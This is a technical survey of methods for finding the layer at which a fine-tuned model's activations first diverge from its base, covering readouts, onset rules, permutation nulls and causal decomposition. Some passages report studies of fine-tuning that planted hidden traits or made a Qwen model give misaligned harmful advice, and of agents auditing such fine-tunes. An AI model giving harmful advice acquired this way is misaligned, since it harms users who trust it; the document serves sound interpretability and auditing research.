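A small divergence can still matter. Suppose a head in the base puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on the name of a city, and in the descendant the split is 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is only 0.01, although the weight on the city has doubled. Conversely, a head that shifts its attention among unimportant tokens can have a much larger divergence.

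The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the state at a middle layer l:

p(l) = softmax(W · Norm(hₗ))

One can then compare the two checkpoints' distributions by their KL divergence, or compare only the log probabilities of two competing answers. This is the natural readout for a deviation in the choice of the next token, since it has the same units, but it misses any information that the output matrix cannot yet decode. One should apply the base checkpoint's normalisation and output matrix to both checkpoints. Otherwise, a change in the output matrix will look like a change in every layer.

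The lens's results are often meaningless in early layers. Training fits the output matrix to the final state, and earlier states can hold the same information along other directions, which later layers convert. The lens may then return unrelated words for both checkpoints, in which case whether the two lists differ is little evidence of whether the checkpoints differ at that layer.

The usual remedy is the tuned lens, which applies a linear correction to each layer's state before the projection, trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. When comparing checkpoints, it is safer to fit the corrections on the base and use them for both, because separately fitted corrections can hide the difference under study. But the tuned lens may predict the answer from information that is present in an early state but that the model itself never uses.

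Another remedy, Patchscope, uses the model's own later layers to interpret a state. It inserts the state into a run on a different prompt, such as one that repeats words in pairs, and records which token the model predicts next.

### Reading the difference itself

Researchers can also apply a readout to the difference between the checkpoints to interpret it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted one model's state from the other's and averaged the differences over the samples, separately for each of the first five tokens. They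 call their method the Activation Difference Lens.

They read the average differences in three ways. The logit lens and Patchscope both turned them into words, and Patchscope gave better results. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference to its states as it generated text, which made the text resemble the fine-tuning data. Of the 20 words that Patchscope ranked highest, between 20 and 80 per cent were relevant to the fine-tuning material. For one Qwen model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, Patchscope's list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

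Minder and colleagues also gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad purpose in 91 per cent of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39 per cent of cases with 50 questions.

An ablation test then checked whether the models make use of the average difference, written δ̄. The researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's state that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part of the original model's state:

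h′ = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned)

where P projects onto δ̄. In all three models tested, this made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse. On ordinary text it made them better in a Qwen3 and a Llama 3.2 model, while a Gemma 3 model got slightly worse, though no more than with control directions. The controls were differences between random pairs of the original model's states, and replacing the state along these generally had little effect. Minder and colleagues infer that the models had overfitted: they had learned to carry the topic of their training data everywhere, whether or not it was relevant.

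The test is good evidence that the layers above the middle use this direction. But Minder and colleagues measured only one layer, so their results don't show how the deviation varies across layers, and the direction could come from any of the layers below.

The method also depends on how narrow the training was. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the fine-tuning text made the agent fail in most cases.

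Averaging picks out the part of a difference that all inputs share. For any set of differences δ,

average of ‖δ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + average of ‖δ − δ̄‖²

so it is easy to calculate how much of the deviation is a constant shift and how much varies with the input. CKA removes the constant part when it subtracts the column means. If fine-tuning did nothing except add the same vector to every state at a layer, the Activation Difference Lens would find it and CKA would remain exactly 1.

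### One pair with several onsets

The readouts ignore different things, so the onset of the same deviation can appear at different layers depending on the readout. Consider a small invented network whose base has the four states from the rotation example at every layer, now with a third coordinate that is always 0. The output matrix reads only the third coordinate, and there is no normalisation. In the descendant, each layer from the second onwards makes one change, and the changes accumulate.

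| Layer | Change in the descendant | Relative difference norm | Cosine | CKA | Change in output score, first input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | All states become 1.5 times as long | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | All states turn through a right angle | 1.80 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | The third and fourth states double in length | 2.14 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 5 | The first two states gain 2 and −2 on the third coordinate | 2.32 | 0 | 0.94 | 2 |

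If the onset is the first layer with any departure from the base, it is layer 2 by the relative difference norm, layer 3 by cosine, layer 4 by CKA and layer 5 by the logit lens. None of these is a measurement error. Choosing the layer with the lowest CKA would also give layer 4, because CKA rises again at layer 5, where the output first changes. Probes trained separately in each checkpoint to tell the first input from the second would succeed at every layer in both, so comparing their accuracy would show no onset.

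If the deviation of interest is a change in the answer, the logit lens or a probe for the relevant property measures it most directly, and the relative difference norm shows how much earlier the states began to differ. The investigator should choose the main readout before seeing the profiles, because there are so many readouts that, for almost any plausible layer, one of them will put the onset there.

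## Deciding which layer counts as the onset

Reporting an onset means reducing a whole profile to a single layer. Several rules do this, and they can disagree widely about the same curve. Suppose that a readout gives these (invented) values for a pair of 12-layer checkpoints, and that the threshold is 0.10 at every layer:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
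| Deviation | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

### Four rules and one curve

The simplest rule is to choose the first layer above the threshold, which is layer 2. However, noise alone can push a layer above the threshold, and the chance of this happening somewhere grows with the number of layers. If each of 32 layers had an independent 5 per cent chance of crossing by accident, at least one would do so in 81 per cent of comparisons.

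A persistence rule requires a run of p consecutive layers above the threshold and takes the first layer of the run:

onset = the smallest l for which M(l + j) > τ(l + j) for every j from 0 to p − 1

With p = 3 the onset is still layer 2, because layers 2 to 4 all exceed 0.10. With p = 5 it is layer 7. We can't tell from the curve alone which is right, because the bump at layers 2 to 4 could be noise, which would make the three-layer rule five layers too early, or a real deviation that fades, which the five-layer rule would miss. A five-layer rule also can't place an onset in the last four layers, so in a 32-layer model it finds nothing that starts after layer 28, a serious drawback when training has mainly changed the output format.

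Change-point detection doesn't need a threshold. The simplest version splits the curve in two at the point that leaves the values in each part as close as possible to that part's mean. Here the best split falls between layers 8 and 9, so the onset is layer 9. The method will find a best split even in pure noise. It works well when the deviation appears in one step, but if the deviation builds up gradually, as it does here from layer 7, the split falls partway up the slope.

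The last rule looks for the layer by which most of the growth has taken place. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues, whose study of onset rules came up earlier, define this accumulation depth as

l₉₀ = the smallest l for which M(l) ≥ M(first) + 0.9 × (highest M − M(first))

In the example, the deviation must reach 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.51, which it first does at layer 11. This rule still yields a layer when every layer exceeds the threshold. But the layer at which a gradual rise is 90 per cent complete comes after the rise starts, so the accumulation depth is not an estimate of the onset.

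### Why the peak is a poor substitute

The highest value in the example is at layer 12. This peak is where the deviation is largest, not necessarily where it begins, although it is easy to find and needs no threshold. Each layer in a residual stream passes on most of the difference it receives, so a deviation that begins halfway up can easily be largest near the end. Liesefeld (2018), in *Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures*, makes a similar criticism about brain recordings, where the time of the peak is the most accessible measure but often an unreliable one.

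The height of the peak is also too large on average, since the highest of many noisy values is usually one whose noise happened to be positive. With 32 layers of independent, normally distributed noise and no deviation at all, the highest value would lie about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse the same problem in studies that compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. If M is now the number of layer pairs, μ the average chance score and σ the size of its fluctuations, they show that

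expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. This is only an upper limit, but it does not require the scores to be independent. Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one network many times, take the maximum again after each shuffle, and compare the real maximum with these. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same procedure and applies each shuffle to all layers at once, which keeps the inputs matched across the layers of a network.

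*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the corrected threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance score. If that score grows faster with model size than the real match does, the correction can reverse a trend across model sizes. Comparing two checkpoints of one architecture avoids this problem, but even a perfect correction would identify the peak rather than the onset.

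### Why chance crossings come in runs

Persistence rules rely on accidents not repeating. With independent layers, the probability of three accidental crossings in a row at a given place would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But the layers of a transformer are far from independent. If δₗ is the difference between the two checkpoints' states after layer l, then

δₗ = δₗ₋₁ + (difference between the two updates at layer l)

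so a difference that is large by chance at one layer is usually still large at the next.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues built their synthetic stack to test how much damage this does. They generated 200 artificial proteins of 40 to 90 residues (the units of a protein chain) and labelled about 12 per cent of the residues as a pocket, the site where another molecule binds. From a chosen stage of the 65-stage stack onwards, they added a signal to the pocket residues, and at every stage they trained a probe to recognise them. They generated the noise with

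εₗ = ρεₗ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) ηₗ

where ηₗ is fresh noise and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring stages. The table gives the onset for each combination of signal, noise and rule. The brackets contain bootstrap intervals, which the researchers obtained by repeatedly drawing proteins at random with replacement, recalculating the whole curve and applying the rule again.

| Signal | True onset | ρ = 0, three stages | ρ = 0.9, three stages | ρ = 0.9, five stages |
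|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, late | 20 | 20 (14–20) | 20 (0–21) | 20 (20–21) |
| Strong, early | 5 | 5 (5–5) | 5 (0–5) | 5 (1–5) |
| Weak, late | 20 | 22 (0–23) | 1 (0–22) | 20 (0–22) |
| None | – | none found | none found | none found |

The error of 19 stages arose because the probe scores stayed close to the threshold of 0.13 throughout, ranging from 0.12 to 0.16. Correlated noise could easily push three early stages over the threshold together. Every bootstrap resample also produced an onset, so only the width of the interval suggested that the onset might be unreliable.

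The five-stage rule's exact match for the weak signal may be partly luck, because its interval still runs from 0 to 22. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend treating an onset with such a wide interval as unresolved. The table has only one outcome for each combination, so it doesn't show how often a three-stage rule would be wrong by this much.

### A threshold from null trajectories

The researchers settled the five-stage rule using these synthetic curves and then applied it to the protein model Boltz-1. They trained a probe on the output of each of the model's 48 blocks to recognise the pocket residues of real proteins.

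To see how well such probes do by chance, they shuffled the pocket labels within each protein and retrained all the probes, 100 times over. This keeps each protein's number of pocket residues and randomises only their positions. In each repetition they used the same shuffled labels at all 48 layers, which gives a null trajectory, a complete curve over depth from labels with no real signal. A fresh shuffle at each layer would have given 48 unrelated values and hidden the correlation between layers that causes false runs.

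With B null trajectories and a permitted error rate α, the threshold τ(l) is the k-th smallest null value at layer l, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(B + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For B = 100 and α = 0.05 this is the 96th smallest value. If there is no signal, the real value is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks among the null values. Only five of those ranks lie above the 96th null value, so the chance of a false crossing at any one layer is at most 5/101, just under 5 per cent.

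Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured the error rate of the whole rule separately. They tested each null trajectory against a threshold built from the other 99 and counted how often the rule found an onset. They did this for four groups of proteins.

| Layers required in a row | Null trajectories with a false onset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% |
| 2 | 22–32% |
| 3 | 12–17% |
| 4 | 5–9% |
| 5 | 4–7% |
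| 7 | 2–4% |

If the 48 layers were independent, about 91 per cent of trajectories would have at least one crossing and about half a per cent would have a run of three. So correlation between layers makes a trajectory somewhat less likely to have a false crossing but much more likely to have a run of them. The five-layer rule has a false-positive rate close to the intended 5 per cent. With 100 trajectories per group, each of these rates could be off by several percentage points, but that is not enough to bring the three-layer rule's rate down to 5 per cent.

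The real curves did not need such a careful rule. In all four groups the probes beat the threshold at all 48 layers, so the onset was always the first layer. The study therefore never located an onset in the middle of a real network, and its evidence that a run of five layers puts the onset in the right place comes entirely from synthetic data. It also covers only one protein model and compares no checkpoints. The warning about short runs should apply to checkpoint pairs too, but there is no reason to expect that five is the right number for them.

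The researchers had named the accumulation depth as a second measure in case this happened, when they had looked at only one of the groups. The groups differ in whether the protein's family and the shape of its pocket resemble structures that were available before the model's training cutoff. The accumulation depth was 14, 15 and 17 for three of the groups and 22 for proteins from familiar families with an unfamiliar pocket. That group was also the latest in two other sets of features. But the researchers calculated no intervals for these depths, and any error in the height or position of the peak affects them.

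### The same problem in brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp hundreds of times a second, and researchers often want to know when the responses to two kinds of stimulus begin to differ. Measurements at neighbouring moments are correlated, as they are at neighbouring layers, and some EEG researchers have long used persistence rules.

*Statistically comparing EEG/MEG waveforms through successive significant univariate tests* examines a rule of this kind that Guthrie and Buchwald proposed in 1991. The length of the run it requires depends on the strength of the correlation and the length of the recording. Piai, Dahlslätt and Maris randomly split real recordings from a single condition into two sets, so that any difference between the sets was accidental. False alarms were more common with shorter required runs, smoother signals and longer recordings. Of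 the 58 published studies they surveyed that used the rule, only 7 per cent had reported the correlation and required a suitable run.

In *Analyzing Event-Related Transients*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally (2020) also found in simulations that requiring three consecutive points left too many false alarms, while requiring five reduced them to the intended rate or below. The match with the protein study is probably a coincidence, because five points was the width of the filter that smoothed their simulated signal, and a different filter would have required a different number.

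Piai and colleagues further object that every error rate given so far assumes there is no effect at any layer. These rates do not limit the chance of placing the onset too early when a real effect begins later. Suppose that the checkpoints differ from layer 20 onwards and that layer 19 crosses the threshold by chance. The five-layer rule then puts the onset at layer 19, because the real crossings complete the run, and requiring a longer run would not prevent this. If layers 17 and 18 also cross, which correlation makes likely, the onset moves to layer 17.

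Many EEG researchers now use cluster-based permutation tests. These tests find runs of adjacent time points where the test statistic exceeds a threshold, sum the statistic within each run, and compare the sums with the largest ones that arise after shuffling the conditions. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data*, warn that such a test does not support claims about when an effect starts or ends. According to *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research*, it supports the claim that two conditions differ, but not that they differ between two particular times. Applied to two checkpoints, the test would likewise support the claim that they differ, but not that they differ from layer 12 onward.

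Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, compared six methods on simulated recordings. Each simulation had 50 trials of noise and 50 trials with an added signal that began at 160 milliseconds, and he ran it 10,000 times. These are the results for four of the methods:

| Method | Median error | Average size of error | Onset too early |
|---|---|---|---|
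| Change-point detection | 24 ms late | 25 ms | 5.6% |
| Cluster-based test | 34 ms late | 34 ms | 0.3% |
| One threshold based on the maximum over all moments | 44 ms late | 46 ms | 1.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg false discovery rate | 22 ms late | 49 ms | 32.3% |

All four methods tend to detect the onset late, because the signal rises from zero and is weakest where it begins. More data reduces the delay, but with 150 trials per condition the cluster test was still typically 18 milliseconds late. The false discovery rate method has the smallest median error only because its many early onsets offset the late ones.

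Rousselet also reports an earlier simulation by Sassenhagen and Draschkow, in which a cluster test placed the onset too early in more than 20 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent in his own. They used noise from a real recording and several electrodes, whereas he used artificial noise and one electrode, and discarded any first cluster that included time zero. Because two similar simulations gave such different results, neither figure is a safe guide to how often the test would place the onset too early in a language model.

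Rousselet suggests first using a test based on the maximum to establish that there is an effect, then using change-point detection to locate its start. Without the first step, change-point detection would produce onsets where there is no effect. This order makes sense for checkpoints too, but his curves had 251 time points, and a method that works well on those may do worse on 32 layers. Nalborczyk and Bürkner instead propose a Bayesian model that fits the whole smooth curve and estimates the odds of an effect at each moment.

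### A null for two checkpoints

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe can find a property within one checkpoint. To test whether two checkpoints differ, we need a null that matches the kind of difference in question.

| Source of the null | What a deviation above the threshold suggests |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the base | The states differ by more than numerical noise |
| Exchanging the two checkpoints' scores on randomly chosen prompts | The difference tends to have the same sign across prompts |
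| Reseeded copies of the descendant | Training shifted the states in a way that is repeatable |
| Control fine-tunes | The deviation is larger than similar training without the studied material would produce |

Exchanging scores requires no further training. The investigator exchanges the same prompts at every layer, for the same reason that the protein study kept its shuffled labels fixed. The method works for a signed readout, such as a difference in log probability, but not for a distance between states, because a distance is the same whichever checkpoint comes first. A low error rate with this method does not show why the checkpoints differ.

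Reseeded copies start from the same base and learn from the same data, but with different random choices, such as the order of the examples. Suppose training shifts a state by s in every copy and adds an independent random part whose average squared length is v. The squared distance between two copies then averages 2v, while the squared distance between the base and a copy averages ‖s‖² + v. The noise level for the comparison with the base is therefore v, or half the average squared distance between copies. But s includes everything the copies learned from the training data, so this null cannot separate the effect of bad medical advice from that of medical text in general.

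Control fine-tunes can separate them. For each control, the investigator measures the deviation from the base at every layer on the same prompts. Each resulting curve is one null trajectory, and it includes the correlation between layers that real training produces.

The difficulty is the compute needed for the control runs. The formula for k gives a valid threshold at the 5 per cent level only when B is at least 19, and at B = 19 the threshold is the highest control value at each layer. With five controls, a descendant that is no different from them would still exceed them all at a given layer with probability 1/6. Running 19 short fine-tunes is practical for a small model but usually not for a very large one. Measuring the error rate of the persistence rule takes even more runs, because it is hard to distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent with only 20 trajectories.

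One way to use a small number of controls well is to reduce each curve to a single number before comparing. Let R(l) be a run's deviation at layer l divided by the average deviation at that layer over all the runs, including the descendant. Then calculate

T = the highest value, over all l, of the smallest of R(l), …, R(l + 4)

which is large only if five consecutive layers stand out together. With B controls, the p-value is

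p = (1 + number of controls whose T is at least as large as the descendant's) / (B + 1)

Gröger and colleagues use a p-value of this form for their maximum. It accounts for both the number of layers and the correlation between them, but with five controls it cannot fall below 1/6. It tests whether any layer deviates unusually, and where the deviation starts has to be estimated separately.

A fully fine-tuned descendant may exceed its controls from the first layer, as the probes in Boltz-1 exceeded their threshold. The onset is then the first layer, even if that is uninformative, and the investigator can also report the accumulation depth if they chose it beforehand. If the curve never meets the rule, the onset is unresolved and should not default to the last layer.

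### How far the onset could move

A bootstrap interval for a pair's onset comes from resampling the prompts, keeping each prompt's values at all layers together. For each resample, the curve is recalculated and the same rule is applied with the threshold already fixed. The number of resamples without an onset should also be reported, because an interval based only on those with one would look too precise.

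Prompts that share a template or a subject are not independent evidence, so it is better to resample them as a group. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled whole families of similar proteins to compare probe scores, the intervals were roughly twice as wide as when they resampled proteins individually.

Resampling prompts measures the uncertainty in the onset for these two checkpoints only. Testing whether another descendant from the same training recipe would have the same onset requires copies trained with different seeds. Rousselet accounts for variation across both participants and trials in EEG by drawing participants at random, then drawing trials within each participant. For checkpoints, one would draw training runs and then prompts, though with only three or four runs the interval will be rough.

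Comparing the onsets of two deviations can also mislead, because a weaker deviation crosses a fixed threshold later even if both start at the same layer. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and two deviations start at layer 10, one growing by 0.02 per layer and the other by 0.01. The stronger one crosses at layer 12 and the weaker one at layer 15. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues account for this by simulating pairs of curves that differ only in signal strength and measuring the resulting delay. They would treat an observed difference in onset as a difference in timing only if it exceeded that delay.

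## Why the first visible layer need not be the cause

Even if an investigator has chosen the readout in advance, kept the error rate low and found a narrow interval around the onset, restoring the base's weights at the onset layer may leave the deviation as large as before. In one situation the onset is certain to be a layer with changed weights, but this seldom helps to explain a change in behaviour.

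### Old weights and new weights

Two checkpoints' updates at layer l can differ because training changed the layer's weights, because the layer receives a different input, or both. To separate these causes, one can run the base's version of the layer on the descendant's state. Write fᴮ and fᴰ for layer l in the base and in the descendant, hᴮ and hᴰ for the states that enter it, and δₗ for the difference between the two checkpoints' states after it. Since each layer adds its update to its input,

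δₗ = δₗ₋₁ + fᴰ(hᴰ) − fᴮ(hᴮ)

Adding and subtracting fᴮ(hᴰ) gives

δₗ = δₗ₋₁ + [fᴮ(hᴰ) − fᴮ(hᴮ)] + [fᴰ(hᴰ) − fᴮ(hᴰ)]

The term δₗ₋₁ is the difference already present in the layer's input. The first bracket is the change in the old weights' output when the input changes, and the second is the change from using the new weights with the input held fixed. The split is exact and requires one extra run of each layer. Because attention reads from earlier positions, h must include the states at every position up to the current one.

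Suppose both checkpoints read the same tokens and their states are identical up to layer l − 1. Then δₗ₋₁ is zero and hᴰ equals hᴮ, so the first bracket is zero. Any difference in the states right after layer l must come from the second bracket, which is nonzero only if the weights of layer l changed. The first exact difference between the complete states is therefore at a layer with changed weights, or at layer 0 if training changed the embedding table.

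This guarantee doesn't extend to the readouts investigators normally use. A probe or a logit lens can show no difference at layer l − 1 even though the states differ in a direction it ignores. A threshold can also hide a small difference, which still enters the next layer. In both cases the first bracket need not be zero at the onset, and the old weights may have produced all of the visible difference.

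Even where the guarantee holds, we can learn little from it about behaviour after full fine-tuning, which changes every layer, though unevenly. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the weight changes in OLMo 2 13B had a norm of only about 0.05 in the early layers and rose steadily after the midpoint. Even with changes that small, the first exact difference appears at layer 1, if not at the embedding. In a model trained further on Tibetan text, *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) found the largest weight changes in the embedding table and the output matrix, though these matrices are very large, which inflates the norm of their changes. To find only the first layer with changed weights, one can compare the two weight files without running either model.

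### Three networks with the same activations

Small invented networks show how little the activations reveal about the cause. Each network has three layers and a state with two coordinates, a hidden one, u, and the output, y. Both start at 0 on the test input. In every descendant, training has changed layer 1 so that it adds 0.2 to u, which it did not do in the base. Layer 2 does nothing. The networks differ only in layer 3:

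| Network | Layer 3 of the base adds to y | Layer 3 of the descendant adds to y | Causal origin of the change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10·max(0, u − 0.1) | 10·max(0, u − 0.1) | Layer 1 |
| B | 0 | 10·max(0, u − 0.1) | Layers 1 and 3 together |
| C | 0 | 1, whatever the value of u | Layer 3 |

In network A, layer 3 is unchanged and has a threshold of 0.1. The base's u never reaches this threshold, but the descendant's u is 0.2, which produces an output of 1. In network B, the base's layer 3 does not use u, so either change alone would leave the output at 0. In network C, no layer uses u, so the change to layer 1 does not affect the output.

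On this input, every base has the state (u, y) = (0, 0) at every layer, and every descendant has the state (0.2, 0) after layers 1 and 2 and (0.2, 1) after layer 3. Because these activations are the same across all three pairs, even a perfectly sensitive readout could not tell the pairs apart. A readout of the full state puts the onset at layer 1, which is the correct origin only for A. A readout of the output puts it at layer 3, which is correct only for C. For B, each readout finds only half of the origin.

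Other inputs can help distinguish networks A and C. If u starts at 0.5, the base in network A outputs 4 and the descendant outputs 6, a difference of 2, while in network C the difference is still 1. But we can interpret these differences only because we know the formula for layer 3, and nobody has such a formula for a layer of a language model. We could also rule out layer 3 in network A by comparing the weight files, but full fine-tuning would have changed every layer a little, so the comparison would not rule out any of them.

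The split does separate these cases, as long as one uses it with care. At layer 3 it attributes the whole output of 1 to the old weights in A and to the new weights in C. In B it attributes everything to the new weights, which is misleading, because they would have done nothing without the change in layer 1. The reason is that the formula tests the new weights on the descendant's state. It is just as correct to test them on the base's state:

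δₗ = δₗ₋₁ + [fᴰ(hᴰ) − fᴰ(hᴮ)] + [fᴰ(hᴮ) − fᴮ(hᴮ)]

All the credit in B now goes to the changed input, and none to the new weights. The two versions agree in A and C. Calculating both is worthwhile because a large disagreement is a sign that changes in different layers depend on each other. Neither version measures a layer's share of the responsibility. In network A, the new weights contribute only 0.2 to a coordinate that isn't the output, yet without that 0.2 the output would not deviate.

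### Onsets that come after the cause

The output readout in network A does not detect u, and a readout of a real network can miss a change in the same way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the states at the objects' positions influenced the predicted count, although a probe could only weakly decode the count from them. Someone using this probe to compare two checkpoints could miss a change there that alters the answer, and place the onset in a later layer, where the count is easier to decode.

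Laubrock found the same mismatch between probes and answers as in the negation example when models judged whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering their sensitivity by 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means the average scores of the two kinds of text are one standard deviation apart. In the two models with a checkpoint after each stage of training, exchanging weights between checkpoints suggested that the change came from the early layers. Comparing how well probes detect authorship would probably have shown little difference between the checkpoints at any depth.

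A deviation may also accumulate without any single layer adding much. Suppose that each of the first 16 layers has changed a little and adds 0.01 to the readout, and that the threshold is 0.10. The onset is layer 11, where the total reaches 0.11. If the contributions simply add up, restoring that layer would remove 0.01 of a final deviation of 0.16, or about 6 per cent. Layer 11 contributed no more than any of the other 15 layers, and one of them would have been the onset if the threshold had been slightly different.

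Old weights can also enlarge a difference. In network A, they turn a change of 0.2 in u into a change of 1 in y. A difference can also grow gradually. If every later layer increases it by 20 per cent, it grows more than sixfold in ten layers without any further change to the weights.

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, report what may be the closest real counterpart to network A. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They trained only a tiny part of these matrices, the entries with the largest gradients before training. Between 70 and 98 per cent of the selected entries were in the first five layers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training 10,000 selected entries by reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 17 to 44 per cent.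 Accuracy reached 41 per cent when they trained the complete LoRA matrices, and 19 per cent when they trained 10,000 randomly chosen entries.

Sehanobish and Lovering then applied the logit lens to each trained model and its base, and measured how much the 25 most probable tokens differed at each layer. The difference was largest in the later layers, far from most of the trained entries. They conclude that the updates "compound through depth".

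That reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Up to 30 per cent of the selected entries were outside the first five layers, and the researchers didn't test which mattered by restoring the early and late entries separately. The logit lens also works poorly in early layers, so it could easily have missed the difference there. Still, the result shows that a profile can peak near the output even when training mostly changed the early layers.

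Reading only one token position can also make a difference appear later than its cause. Suppose new weights in layer 3 change the state at a marker in the chat template, and an unchanged attention head in layer 18 copies this change to the last position, whose state determines the next token. A readout at the last position will put the onset at layer 18, although the change began in layer 3. In the negation example, the change also began several layers before it reached the last position.

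The pattern seems to be common. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models with LoRA on twelve tasks each. A model generating text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. A token's key helps determine how much attention it gets, and its value is the content that an attention head copies. They swapped caches between the original and fine-tuned models to test whether the new behaviour depends on how the model has processed the earlier tokens or on the weights it uses while writing the answer.

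Habits such as always replying in German mostly transferred to the original model when it received the fine-tuned model's cache, and mostly disappeared from the fine-tuned model when it received the original's. A tendency to give harmful advice transferred too. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 7B gave misaligned answers in 7.2 per cent of cases. The original model gave none with its own cache, but gave them in 4.8 per cent of cases with the fine-tuned model's. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format generally did not transfer, so the changes behind them must act mainly while the model writes the answer.

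For the habits and tendencies, a few positions in the system prompt and the chat template accounted for most of the effect. The tokens there were the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stored the behaviour at those positions. A layer profile taken only at the first word of the answer would have missed where the deviation began. One case resembled network B. When Loos and Eberle exchanged the cache for every prompt token except the last, a Qwen model gave harmful advice only if it had both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights.

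The cache contains all layers, so these experiments locate the change by position but not by depth. The fine-tuned models also seemed to depend less on their cache after training with higher learning rates or with full fine-tuning. An easy remedy is to calculate the readout at every position of the shared text and report the position along with the onset.

### Onsets that come before the cause

The opposite error happens when the readout detects an early change that doesn't affect the behaviour, like the one in u in network C. Full fine-tuning produces many such changes, and a control fine-tune accounts only for those that any similar training would cause. It can't rule out changes that are specific to the training data being studied but irrelevant to the chosen behaviour, such as a shift towards medical vocabulary in a model that has also learned to give bad medical advice.

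Zhou found a real case close to network C in OpenMath2, a model trained further on mathematics. Its late layers moved the preference for the mathematical answer by more than three logits even when Zhou fed them states from the base model, which had not had this training. The effect therefore depended little on how training had changed the earlier layers, though a sensitive readout would presumably have placed the onset in those layers.

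A probe for the right property can still lead to this error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe may detect only something correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and that later layers may never use the information it decodes.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on answers of "True" or "False". It used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a state as a combination of a few learned directions called features, and ranked the features separately by how strongly a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's preference between the two answers was to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both measures flipped the answer much more often than removing the same number that ranked highly only for the probe. If fine-tuning altered only features that mattered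 to the probe but not to the answer, the probe would show an onset but the answers would hardly change.

An early change can also affect an answer's score until a later layer cancels it. Suppose the descendant's layer 4 adds 3 to the score, its layer 10 subtracts 3, and its layer 20 adds 1. The logit lens shows a deviation of 3 from layer 4 to layer 9, none from layer 10 to layer 19, and 1 from layer 20 onwards. The early deviation is larger than the final one and lasts six layers, so even a rule that requires five consecutive layers of deviation would place the onset at layer 4, although the final deviation originates at layer 20.

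The effect of restoring layer 4 depends on whether training also changed layer 10. If training gave layer 10 new weights that always subtract 3, restoring layer 4 alone changes the final deviation from 1 to −2, and the investigator may think that layer 4 is very important. Restoring both layers leaves the deviation at 1. If layer 10 still has its old weights and only reacts to the unusual input, restoring layer 4 alone also removes that reaction, so the deviation stays at 1. This kind of reaction does occur. Sehanobish and Lovering mention that in earlier work by Meng and colleagues, later computation often corrected small edits to early layers.

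### Large changes and important layers

The most direct published evidence concerns the size of the change at each layer. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama 2 (7 billion). They used six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. For every layer, they measured the change in attention patterns by KL divergence, averaged over positions and heads, and used CKA and the logit lens to compare the states before and after training.

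They then estimated which parts of each fine-tuned model mattered for its task, with a method called edge attribution patching. It treats the network as a graph in which each edge runs from one component, such as an attention head, to a later one that reads its output. The researchers made a corrupted copy of each input by masking the informative words, such as "tedious" in a film review. The score of an edge is

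score = | average of g · (a − a′) |

where a and a′ are the activations that the edge supplies for the intact and the corrupted input, and g is the gradient of the task score with respect to the input of the receiving component. The score approximates how much the task score would change if the edge carried the corrupted activation, without a separate run for every edge. Li and colleagues kept the 400 edges with the highest scores and added up the scores within each layer.

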